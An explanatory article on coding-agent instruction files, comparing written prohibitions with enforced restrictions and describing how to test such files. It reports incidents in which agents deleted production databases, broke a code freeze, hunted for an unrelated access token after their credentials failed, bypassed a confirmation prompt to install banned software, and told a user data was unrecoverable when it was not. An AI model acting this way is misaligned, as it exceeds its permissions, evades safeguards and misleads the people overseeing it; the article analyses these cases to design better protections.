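Agents broke users' instructions in 40.4% of the incidents, making this the most common type of failure. The category covers any explicit constraint the user gave, in a file or in the chat, and the published counts don't separate the two. They also exclude sessions in which the agent obeyed its instructions and there was nothing to report.

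## Written prohibitions compared with enforced restrictions

The payments file prohibits the agent from changing the production database. That line can influence which commands the model writes, but not what happens to them afterwards. As Sharma points out, nothing in the agent checks whether it followed the rules.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to record a reason for each refund, which requires a new column in the database. The agent writes a migration (a script that changes the database's structure) and tests it by running it. The migration tool connects to the address in the developer's settings, which should be the local test database but is still production because the developer was investigating a complaint yesterday. The prohibition may lead the agent to check the address before running the migration. If it doesn't, the production server accepts the developer's password and the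 migration changes real data.

In a similar incident in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. A ban on changing production is little help in such a case, because an agent that mistakes the database for a test copy has no reason to apply it.

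Now suppose the laptop has only the password for the local database. The agent makes the same mistake and runs the same command, but the production server rejects the login, so the data doesn't change. The restriction works equally well if the agent never read the rule, lost it when the harness compacted the session, or misunderstood it.

For any one route to the database, the chance of damage is the chance that the agent tries it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The written rule makes an attempt less likely, while taking away the password reduces the chance of success to zero. Researchers have measured compliance with harmless conventions, and agents may well obey a ban on destructive actions more reliably. But even if agents complied in 99.9% of sessions, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent sessions would be 63%.

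An enforced restriction prevents damage only through the route it closes. The agent may still find a working production password in a forgotten file. It can also write a migration that deletes refunds without running it. If someone on the team merges the migration, the deployment system, which has the production password, will run it on production.

### What each restriction covers

Several kinds of enforced restriction could protect the payments database, and they act at different moments:

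| Restriction | When it acts | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Before the harness runs a command | A listed command, such as the one that runs migrations | The same change made with an unlisted command |
| Separate credentials | When the agent connects to the database | Any change to production, whatever the command | A production password stored somewhere else the agent can read |
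| Hook | Before or after an action | Any migration whose settings contain the production address | Cases its author didn't program |
| Required tests | Before a merge | A migration that breaks the tests | Commands the agent has already run, and defects the tests don't cover |
| Human review | Before a merge, or before a command if the harness asks | A migration the reviewer recognizes as dangerous | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

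Claude Code's permission rules can allow a command, forbid it or make the harness ask the user first. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) explains that these rules match the tool, the wording of a command, a file path or a web domain. A rule against the migration command would therefore usually also block the migrations that the agent needs to run on the local test database.

Claude Code also has a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that commands can reach. It can hide named password files and settings from those commands. But a list of permitted addresses doesn't automatically block the others. According to Yan, the developer or the organization also has to switch on a stricter setting.

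Anthropic recommends PreToolUse hooks for blocking an action. These are scripts that the harness runs automatically before the action. The team can program a hook to read the settings, determine which of the two databases a migration targets, and refuse it if the target is production. Some of Claude Code's hooks use a language model instead of fixed code to make the decision. These hooks make a violation even less likely, but the agent can still commit one.

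A team can enforce tests and human review by setting its code host to refuse a merge until the tests pass and a colleague approves the proposed change, though approval adds little protection if nobody reads the change. These checks are the main protection against a harmful migration that the deployment system would run later, but they come too late to stop a command the agent has already run.

The maker of a tool can remove a capability for all its users. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announced that version 8 of Prisma's database tools no longer has a command to reset a database, because coding agents kept wiping production databases.

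### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software in the browser. The agent wiped the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The instruction file apparently contained a rule against unapproved changes. Replit (2025) had documented on July 11, about a week earlier, that its agent automatically reads a file named `replit.md`. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent wrote that it had violated a directive in that file: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, but Lemkin also said the agent had ignored a directive file, according to Analytics India Magazine's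 *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it*.

Lemkin had also declared a freeze on all changes, but this too was only an instruction. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later complaint that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. In a video, he said he had told the agent eleven times in capitals "not to do this", which may refer to the database changes or to the records the agent had invented.

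The agent was working on the development version of the application but had access to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback function did so by the next day. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Masad expected the separation to "prevent this categorically".

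On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't work, it searched for others and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

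Crane writes that PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project configuration, in addition to those in Cursor's system prompt, but it is unclear whether any of them specifically mentioned deleting a storage volume. In its explanation, the agent quoted an emphatic instruction never to guess and a ban on "destructive/irreversible git commands". The deletion was not a git command, so it violated the ban's purpose but not its wording.

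Nobody had meant to give the agent this access. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted to particular operations. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, responds that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because Railway's narrower tokens are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to an operation such as managing domains.

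PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup because the newer ones seemed to have disappeared with the volume. A few days later, Railway recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API (the interface that programs use) deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

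Neither case shows how often written rules fail, because news outlets don't report sessions in which a rule worked. In both, the main remedy was a change to the infrastructure. Replit's separation of databases should prevent the same deletion from happening again, while Railway's delay gives the customer time to undo a mistaken deletion, whether an agent or a person made it.

### A general instruction and a specific ban

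An agent can also break a ban because another instruction conflicts with it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes such a case at a research laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lab's main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had unrestricted command-line access. Its standing guidelines included "Be resourceful before asking" and advice to ask first about anything uncertain, but no rule on installing software.

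One day, the agent recommended installing a new developer tool immediately. A second agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the first one's work, objected that nobody had examined the tool's security, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then told the main agent to hold off on installing it, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. He replied "continué", which he normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent said that it would install the tool with his approval and began at once.

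The first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt. The agent ran the command again with an option that answers yes automatically, which installed 107 components and overwrote the agent's list of 17 existing skills. It then installed a package system-wide, tried and failed to set up a login, and finally tried to install more software as administrator. The operating system blocked this last step because the agent lacked permission. Twelve minutes after the start, the head of the lab noticed and told the agent to stop, which it did.

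The confirmation prompt and the missing permission both interrupted the agent, but only the missing permission was an enforced restriction, because anyone who could run the command, including the agent, could also answer the prompt. A confirmation step protects against an agent only if the answer has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a person's phone.

Cuadros and Maiga call the failure a "directive weighting error", in which a general instruction to be resourceful outweighed a specific ban. They suggest that the forwarded thread made the general instruction more prominent by stressing how useful and easy to install the tool was. They also consider simpler explanations. The environment was very permissive, the agent had been inclined to install the tool all along, and models sometimes handle conflicting instructions badly whatever else they have read. "Continué" was also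 ambiguous. One case isn't enough to separate these causes, and Cuadros, who built the system, took part in the incident.

The general instruction was in the agent's permanent configuration, whereas the ban was only in a message. The agent might have obeyed the ban if somebody had added it to the guidelines. Cuadros and Maiga instead recommend that software enforce such decisions, because an agent can follow a competing instruction over any message. The same reasoning applies to a ban in an instruction file, since the agent can also follow other text over it.

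Recovery took much longer than the incident. The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide package the next day, but missed the 107 components and the overwritten list. People discovered those only days later, during a detailed examination.

### How many written rules software can enforce

Teams may be unable to convert most of their written prohibitions into settings. Yan checked 870 security rules, drawn from 481 public projects with a CLAUDE.md, for equivalents among Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. Under the strictest standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule without blocking many safe actions, the figure was 4.4%.

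A permission rule can block the command `rails credentials`, and another can make the harness request approval before it pushes code. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none inspects what a commit contains. The wording of a written rule doesn't show whether a control can enforce it, since rules with "never" or "do not" had a matching control about as often as rules with "always".

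A rule with no matching built-in control may still be enforced in another way. Yan counted only controls that need no programming, which excludes hooks, required tests and separate credentials. He also didn't check whether projects had switched on the controls that did match. The payments team's ban on changing production would probably fail the strict standard, because a permission rule can't determine which database a command will reach, but separate credentials enforce the ban well.

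Where no built-in control exists, a team can program its own check. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to do this for a whole instruction file. It splits the file into single rules, keeping the headings above each one so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't affect the rest of the project. It then turns each rule into one of four kinds of check:

- For a rule about commands, a small program intercepts the command before it runs. If the rule forbids it, the agent gets an error message that names the rule.
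- For a rule about how to write code, a program searches the code for forbidden patterns.
- For a rule about which parts of the project may use which others, a program maps the connections between files.
- For a design principle that needs judgment, a language model reviews the change, but it can only issue a warning.

Sharma tested the system on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. A language model generated an AGENTS.md for each project from its contributor guides and settings. In every condition the agent had this file in its prompt. In two of them it also got up to five rounds of feedback, either from the automatic checks or from a second model that compared its work with the file:

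| What the agent received | Changes with no violation at the end | Tasks solved | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 185 seconds |
| The file and a second model's criticism | 50.3% | 52.3% | 379 seconds |
| The file and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 240 seconds |

The checks raised compliance by 21 points, but the comparison favors them because the same checks corrected the agent during its work and decided at the end whether it had complied. An agent that can see the errors it will be graded on and try again should score higher. The checks also reported some false errors. When people inspected 384 violations reported in the projects' existing code, 17% were not real, so part of the 88.3% compliance rate may come from changes the agent made to satisfy a faulty check.

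SWE-bench's own tests measured the increase in solved tasks, so it doesn't have this problem. The increase was 13 tasks out of 300, which would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.031). The extra rounds alone probably don't explain it, since the agent that received a second model's criticism also had extra rounds and solved no more tasks than the agent with only the file. At the least, the checks did not reduce task success overall.

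The 50.3% for the second model's criticism is doubtful. Sharma reports the same result for those changes under both the automatic checks and the second model's own verdict (151 of 300 without a violation, and an average of 1.01 violations). The two methods give very different results for the other two conditions, so one of the matching figures may be a mistake. This makes the experiment weak evidence that a model's criticism worsens compliance.

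With the automatic checks, only violations involving code patterns remained. Those involving commands and project structure disappeared, as far as the checks could detect, which is to be expected when a check stops a command before it runs.

### Why the prohibition still belongs in the file

The agents in the *ContextCov* experiment had both the written rules and the checks, so the 88.3% figure is not evidence that a team can delete the rules, and there are several reasons to keep them.

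An agent can mistake an unexplained restriction for a fault. When the PocketOS agent's credentials didn't work, it looked for others. After the Cincinnati incident, the lab's agent reported that the process had failed because "a necessary dependency is not installed", as if the blocked administrator command were a technical problem to solve. If the payments file contains the ban on changing production, an agent whose login is rejected has some reason to conclude that the team intended the rejection. No experiment has tested whether agents make fewer attempts to get around a restriction when the file explains it. Dhuri's boundary tests come closest, but they produced too few attempts for a comparison.

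The written rule also prevents failed attempts. An agent told not to run migrations on production can write the script, test it locally and leave the production run to the deployment system. Without the rule, it might spend several steps trying and failing to connect.

Written instructions can cover cases that nobody listed in advance. If the payments team later installs a web page for managing the database, the written ban applies to it immediately, but the permission rules won't until somebody updates them. Most projects also have only written instructions for rules about judgment or meaning, such as which customer details are too sensitive to log.

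A written boundary can have a large effect. Yan cites a review that found agents acted outside their assigned scope at a rate of 17.1% without a sentence declaring that scope, and never did with one. That result comes from one set-up, and it doesn't mean the true rate with the sentence is zero. But a drop of that size would still be useful alongside an enforced restriction, because the restriction would have fewer attempts to block.

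### Where enforcement falls short

Lists of forbidden actions are rarely complete because there are usually several ways to do the same thing. The review Yan cites rated agents' built-in lists of blocked commands as 69.0 to 98.6% fragile. Railway had a similar gap, since it had safeguards for deletions made in its dashboard but not for those made through its API. Separate credentials are safer because the team only has to decide what the agent may access, not foresee every command it might use. But somebody still has to find the old passwords and tokens on each developer's machine.

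Restrictions also block legitimate work. *ContextCov* deliberately interprets unclear rules strictly. If the file says "Use pnpm", which is a tool for installing JavaScript packages, it blocks three competing tools everywhere, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma prefers this error because a developer can correct a false alarm but may never notice a violation. He also considers an ambiguous rule a defect that the team should fix in the file.

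Whether that is right depends on the number of alarms. The checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code of the 12 projects, or about 450 per project. If 17% are wrong, a typical team would have to sort through more than 70 false alarms and nearly 400 real violations that it has apparently tolerated so far. Developers who see many false alarms may start to approve exceptions without reading them. It makes sense to strictly block only the few actions that can cause serious damage, and to have code style checks just report violations.

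*ContextCov* is also not a security barrier. Sharma designed it to stop a well-meaning agent from making mistakes, and assumes that trusted people write the instruction file. If an attacker can edit the file, the system will turn the attacker's rules into checks.

Every restriction has to be kept up to date. *ContextCov* regenerates checks only for the edited parts of an instruction file, and it can't detect when an unedited line is out of date. The agents that received an outdated test command from Mehtiyev's team usually noticed and found the current tests. If a check had blocked every command except the outdated one, they could not have run those tests until a person intervened.

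Other restrictions fail silently. Suppose the payments team's hook blocks migrations that contain the production server's address, and the team moves the database to a new server but forgets to update the hook. The hook then allows migrations on the new production database without an error. Separate credentials would still protect the data, provided the new server doesn't accept the agent's test password.

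## How to write a file and test whether it helps

Here is one way for the payments team to revise its file. It assumes that the team adopted string identifiers recently, so the older handlers still return numbers:

```
# AGENTS.md

- The card processor sometimes completes a refund even though our request
  timed out. When retrying a refund, reuse its idempotency key. Any change to
  refund retries needs a test that submits one refund twice and expects one
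  payment. Don't add idempotency keys elsewhere unless the task asks for them.
- Start the local database with `make db`, then run the tests with `make test`.
  The full suite takes about 12 minutes.
- New handlers return identifiers as strings, even though older ones return
  numbers.
- Store amounts of money as whole cents in an integer.
- Write log messages through `src/log.py`, not with `print`. Never log card
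  numbers, even where existing code does.
- Never change the production database. The deployment system runs migrations
  there. If a database login fails, stop and report it.
- Where a convention here disagrees with existing code and doesn't say which
  wins, follow the code. Report the disagreement in your final message.
```

Some of these changes have experiments behind them. Others rest on judgement, meaning that practitioners recommend them or that they follow from how the software works:

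| Original line | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Senior backend engineer | Replaced by a fact and a requirement about refunds | Experiments, mostly on single answers |
| Test command and duration | Kept | Judgement, with weak experimental support |
| Local database | Kept, in the order the agent needs it | Judgement |
| Folders | Deleted | Experiments |
| String identifiers | Overrides the older handlers | Experiments |
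| Whole cents | Kept | Experiments |
| Logging | Now forbids logging card numbers | Judgement |
| Production database | Explained, and paired with a restriction | Judgement |
| (New) | Existing code wins other conflicts | Experiments in a slightly different set-up |

The role line is gone because nobody can check whether the agent followed it, and no experiment has shown that an expert identity makes code more correct. The new line contains a fact that the agent can't find in the repository and a requirement that a test can check. Its last sentence limits the requirement to refunds, because a broader rule in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* led Codex to require keys on endpoints whose task descriptions didn't mention keys.

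The agent can list the folders itself, and Gloaguen's agents did not reach the relevant files any sooner when they had an overview. According to *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), Gloaguen's team recommends including only what the agent needs for its tasks. Anthropic suggests asking of every line, "Would removing this cause Claude to make mistakes?" and deleting the line if the answer is no.

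The line on whole cents may be necessary even if all the existing code already uses them. Without a written standard, Mohammadi's agents often failed to copy the better form from the code.

Length is a weaker reason to delete a line, because McMillan found no detectable loss of compliance in files of up to 500 lines. Anthropic also suggests adding emphasis, such as "IMPORTANT", to improve compliance. It's unclear how much this helps, because Claude Code already precedes the file with an instruction to follow all of it exactly. Codex adds no such instruction, and Xu and Wu found that it followed outdated conventions even more often than Claude Code did.

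The identifier line states that it takes priority over the older handlers. Zhu and colleagues found that a written rule that states its priority overrides existing code far more reliably than a code example does. The last line of the file adapts Xu and Wu's corrective sentence, which they tested in a developer's personal file. It will probably work in the project's file too, since both harnesses put the two files in the same message. But nobody has tested it there, or together with an exception like the one for identifiers.

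The two critical prohibitions also need restrictions outside the file. For the production database, the team removes the production password from every machine where the agent runs and requires a colleague's approval before merging a migration. For card numbers, the team adds a required test that makes a payment with a dummy card and fails if the number appears in the log. The instruction to stop after a failed login gives the agent an alternative to searching for another password, which is what the PocketOS agent did. No experiment has tested whether such an instruction helps.

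### What other projects write and how they maintain it

A team could also start from the template in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which was derived from 3,387 files in 1,000 GitHub repositories. Instruction files appeared in 66.2% of the more popular half of these repositories and 50.2% of the less popular half. Both figures are far above the 26.3% in Zarzycki's census because the sample came from projects that had received pull requests from coding agents.

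Among the more popular projects with instruction files, 42.2% had files in more than one format, so agents can receive different instructions. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Of 386 pairs of sections on the same topic, 16.1% gave divergent guidance, although none flatly contradicted each other. Some of the differences may be intentional, since only about half of the pairs clearly applied to the same part of the project.

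It's less clear how often developers update these files. Shanto and colleagues found a median of two recorded edits per file, and 40.4% of files had only one. Their edit histories came from the same dataset of agents' pull requests, which would miss edits people made directly, so the true numbers are probably higher. In Zarzycki's census, 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them, but Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed. Companies may update these files less often than popular open-source projects do, but the studies also counted different things.

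The template sorts sixteen topics into three tiers, based on how common each topic is and what share of the recorded changes to its headings were additions rather than deletions.

| Tier | Rule | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Required | In at least 50% of files, averaged over the four formats | Dos and don'ts, build commands, repository structure, tool settings, examples, domain models, tests, interfaces, architecture, code style |
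| Gap | Less common, but at least 80% of heading changes were additions | Security, when to update the file, ownership and contacts, git and pull requests |
| Recommended | The rest | Project overview, performance |

"Required" is a misleading name because the tiers reflect what developers write. Shanto and colleagues call their cut-offs heuristic and didn't test whether agents do better with the template. Repository structure is in the top tier even though experiments suggest that agents gain little from it. The averaging method also affects which tier a topic falls in. Git and pull-request conventions appear in about 53% of all the files but only 15.4% of the Cursor files. The average gives the 65 Cursor files as much weight as the 1,677 AGENTS.md files, which lowers the topic's figure to 43.8% and moves the topic out of the top tier.

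The template is more useful for checking what a file omits than for having a model write one. The original payments file, for instance, had nothing on security. With the template, GPT-4o-mini covered 82.8% of the topics, up from 18.7% without it. But when the researchers also gave the model three example files and compared 278 topics with what developers had written, it had fully preserved the developers' intent in only 19.4% of them. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

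Shanto and colleagues recommend reviewing the file after an agent's mistake, after a change to commands or structure, and at regular intervals. An agent can do part of this review. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had Claude models audit a repository with 47 known outdated statements. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them on average, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. Nine audits by three models all missed the same twelve statements. An automatic check is more dependable for facts that a program can test, such as whether `make db` still works.

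### A test with three conditions

To find out whether the revised file helps, the payments team can have the agent redo tasks the team has already completed. The agent starts from the code as it was before the change, and the team's tests for that change stay hidden until the agent has finished. Khatri, who built his tasks this way, also removed the later commits and blocked access to GitHub so the agent couldn't look up the solution. The team should leave out any task that inspired a line in the file, because results on that task would be biased in the file's favor.

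The test also needs tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. Finding them takes work. Khatri screened 84 candidates with Codex to add four. A team that screens tasks this way needs fresh runs for the comparison. Otherwise, some tasks will be in the test only because of one lucky or unlucky attempt, and that attempt will also count towards the result.

The same agent then does every task under three conditions: with no instruction file, with the team's file, and with a neutral file of equal length. The neutral file could describe the project's history but leave out any facts, conventions or prohibitions that affect the tasks.

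Comparing the team's file with no file shows whether the file helps. The neutral file controls for the effect of giving the model more text, or any instruction file. If both files raise the success rate equally, the team's particular lines aren't responsible. This is a real possibility, since Zhang's random rules did as well as the curated ones. The neutral file can also help explain a drop in the success rate. In Dhuri's study, it showed that the rules caused Codex's drop, not the extra text. To find out which line caused a change, the team would have to remove lines one at a time, which takes many more runs.

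Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, the harness and the developer's personal files. Mistakes here are easy to make:

- Dhuri didn't specify a model for Codex, so it used its default instead of the one he had planned. Gemini CLI recorded two different models within a single step in 62 of its steps.
- When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old tasks, the agent took the date from the computer's clock, which made old deadlines look imminent. A rule about deadlines then led it to decline the task in 7 of 30 runs.
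- Claude Code's bare mode skips CLAUDE.md, so a test script that used it would run all three conditions without a file.

The team should keep three scores separate, because a file can improve one and worsen another:

| Score | What to measure for the payments file |
|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the change passes the hidden tests, including one in which a refund times out |
| Compliance | Whether new handlers return strings, and whether log messages go through `src/log.py` |
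| Cost | Tokens, money and time per task |

A test needs to measure compliance without the file too. The neutral file also helps interpret cost. In Dhuri's study, Claude Code's three-step tasks cost about three cents more with the rules than with no file, but almost the same as with the neutral file. The small extra cost, if it was real, came from having a file, not from the rules. With Codex, tasks cost more with the rules than with the neutral file.

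### What a single run can hide

*Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, shows how misleading a single run can be. Griffiths tested a twelve-line AGENTS.md on a VS Code extension, using GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. The first comparison used one run per condition. On the harder of two tasks, the agent produced identical output with and without the file, but was 44% slower and 41% more expensive with it.

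Griffiths then ran each condition five times and compared the medians, which reversed the result. With the file, the agent did 9 to 10% better on the same task, and on the other task it took 27% less time and cost 24% less. In two of the five runs of the harder task without the file, the agent wasted time finding its way around the repository or built a production version that nobody had asked for. It did neither in any run with the file.

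With only five runs, a split of two in five against none in five could easily arise by chance (p = 0.44), and two tasks can't represent a whole project. The test had no neutral file, and the foundation maintains the AGENTS.md format, so it has an interest in a good result. The reversal is the most useful part, because it shows that a developer who tries a file once and looks at the bill may draw the wrong conclusion.

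An agent's score can vary between runs even on a large set of tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero didn't make the results repeatable.

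### How many tasks and runs the test needs

Suppose the agent solves 50% of tasks without the file and the team wants to detect a rise to 60%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent runs needed in each condition:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a file with no effect would produce a false alarm in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Each p(1 − p) is the variance of a single run that either passes or fails. For 50% and 60%:

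```
n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384
```

Three conditions would take 1,152 runs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's short replays cost about 12 cents each, so the whole test would cost about $140 at that rate. GPT-5.2 with generated files cost 47 cents per task in Gloaguen's new benchmark, which would bring the total to about $540. Finding enough tasks is harder than paying for the runs, because the formula assumes that every run is independent and has its own task.

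Pairing reduces the number of tasks. If the agent does every task under both conditions, the team can compare the results task by task, and it no longer matters that some tasks are harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of comparison and provides a sample-size formula that allows for repeated runs. With k runs per task in each condition, the number of tasks is:

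```
n = 7.84 × (V + 2W/k) / d²
```

The average effect to be detected is d. W is the variance between repeated runs of the same task, and V is the variance in the file's true effect from one task to another. For illustration, suppose that d is 10 points, W is 0.10 and V is 0.04, which means that the file's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks:

| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs for two conditions |
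|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 | 378 |
| 3 | 84 | 504 |
| 10 | 48 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 32 | – |

More repeats reduce W/k but leave V unchanged, so in this example no number of repeats makes up for having fewer than 32 tasks. Running three refund tasks a thousand times would show precisely how the file affects those three tasks, but very little about its effect on the team's other work. Counting three runs of one task as three independent results also makes the margin of error look smaller than it is, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations.

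Khatri estimated by simulation that detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take 120 to 200 tasks. This is more than the 84 in the example, perhaps because results varied more between his tasks or because he compared three conditions at once. With three runs per task in two conditions, his estimate requires 720 to 1,200 runs, about as many as the 768 needed without pairing, so pairing reduces the number of tasks but not the number of runs. With his own 17 tasks, he had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

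In Khatri's figures for 17 tasks, going from 3 runs per task to 10 raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. This contradicts his claim that adding repeats "barely helps". A team with few tasks should therefore repeat them, while remembering that they may not be typical.

The payments team probably doesn't have 120 suitable tasks, but it can still look for large effects. By the first formula, detecting a rise in compliance from 50% to 90% takes about 17 independent runs per condition. A small test can also reveal a large loss such as Codex's 31-point drop with Dhuri's rules, which appeared in a test of twelve services with one run each. With three conditions and several scores, some differences will look significant by chance, so the team should choose its main comparison before it sees the results.

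### When to test again

A test result applies only to the model, harness and file version tested. A new model may already avoid the mistake a rule was meant to prevent, or it may interpret a line differently. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. After a model change, the team reruns the original task without the rule to see whether the mistake returns.

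A few successful replays are not enough evidence to remove a rule. It takes 29 successful runs in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. The team might accept less evidence for removing a convention about log messages. The ban on changing the production database should stay no matter how many replays succeed.

Updates to the harness can matter as much as a new model. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the agent's code worse, and the company removed it four days later. This affected even developers who had not changed their model or instruction file. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality, and the company now runs broader tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

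The payments team couldn't have detected it either, because detecting a fall from 60% to 57% takes about 4,200 independent runs per condition by the first formula. Replaying a small set of tasks after each model change, major harness update or substantial edit to the file can reveal only much larger problems. The team can check the file's commands and paths more often, on every proposed change, because a script can do it without a model.
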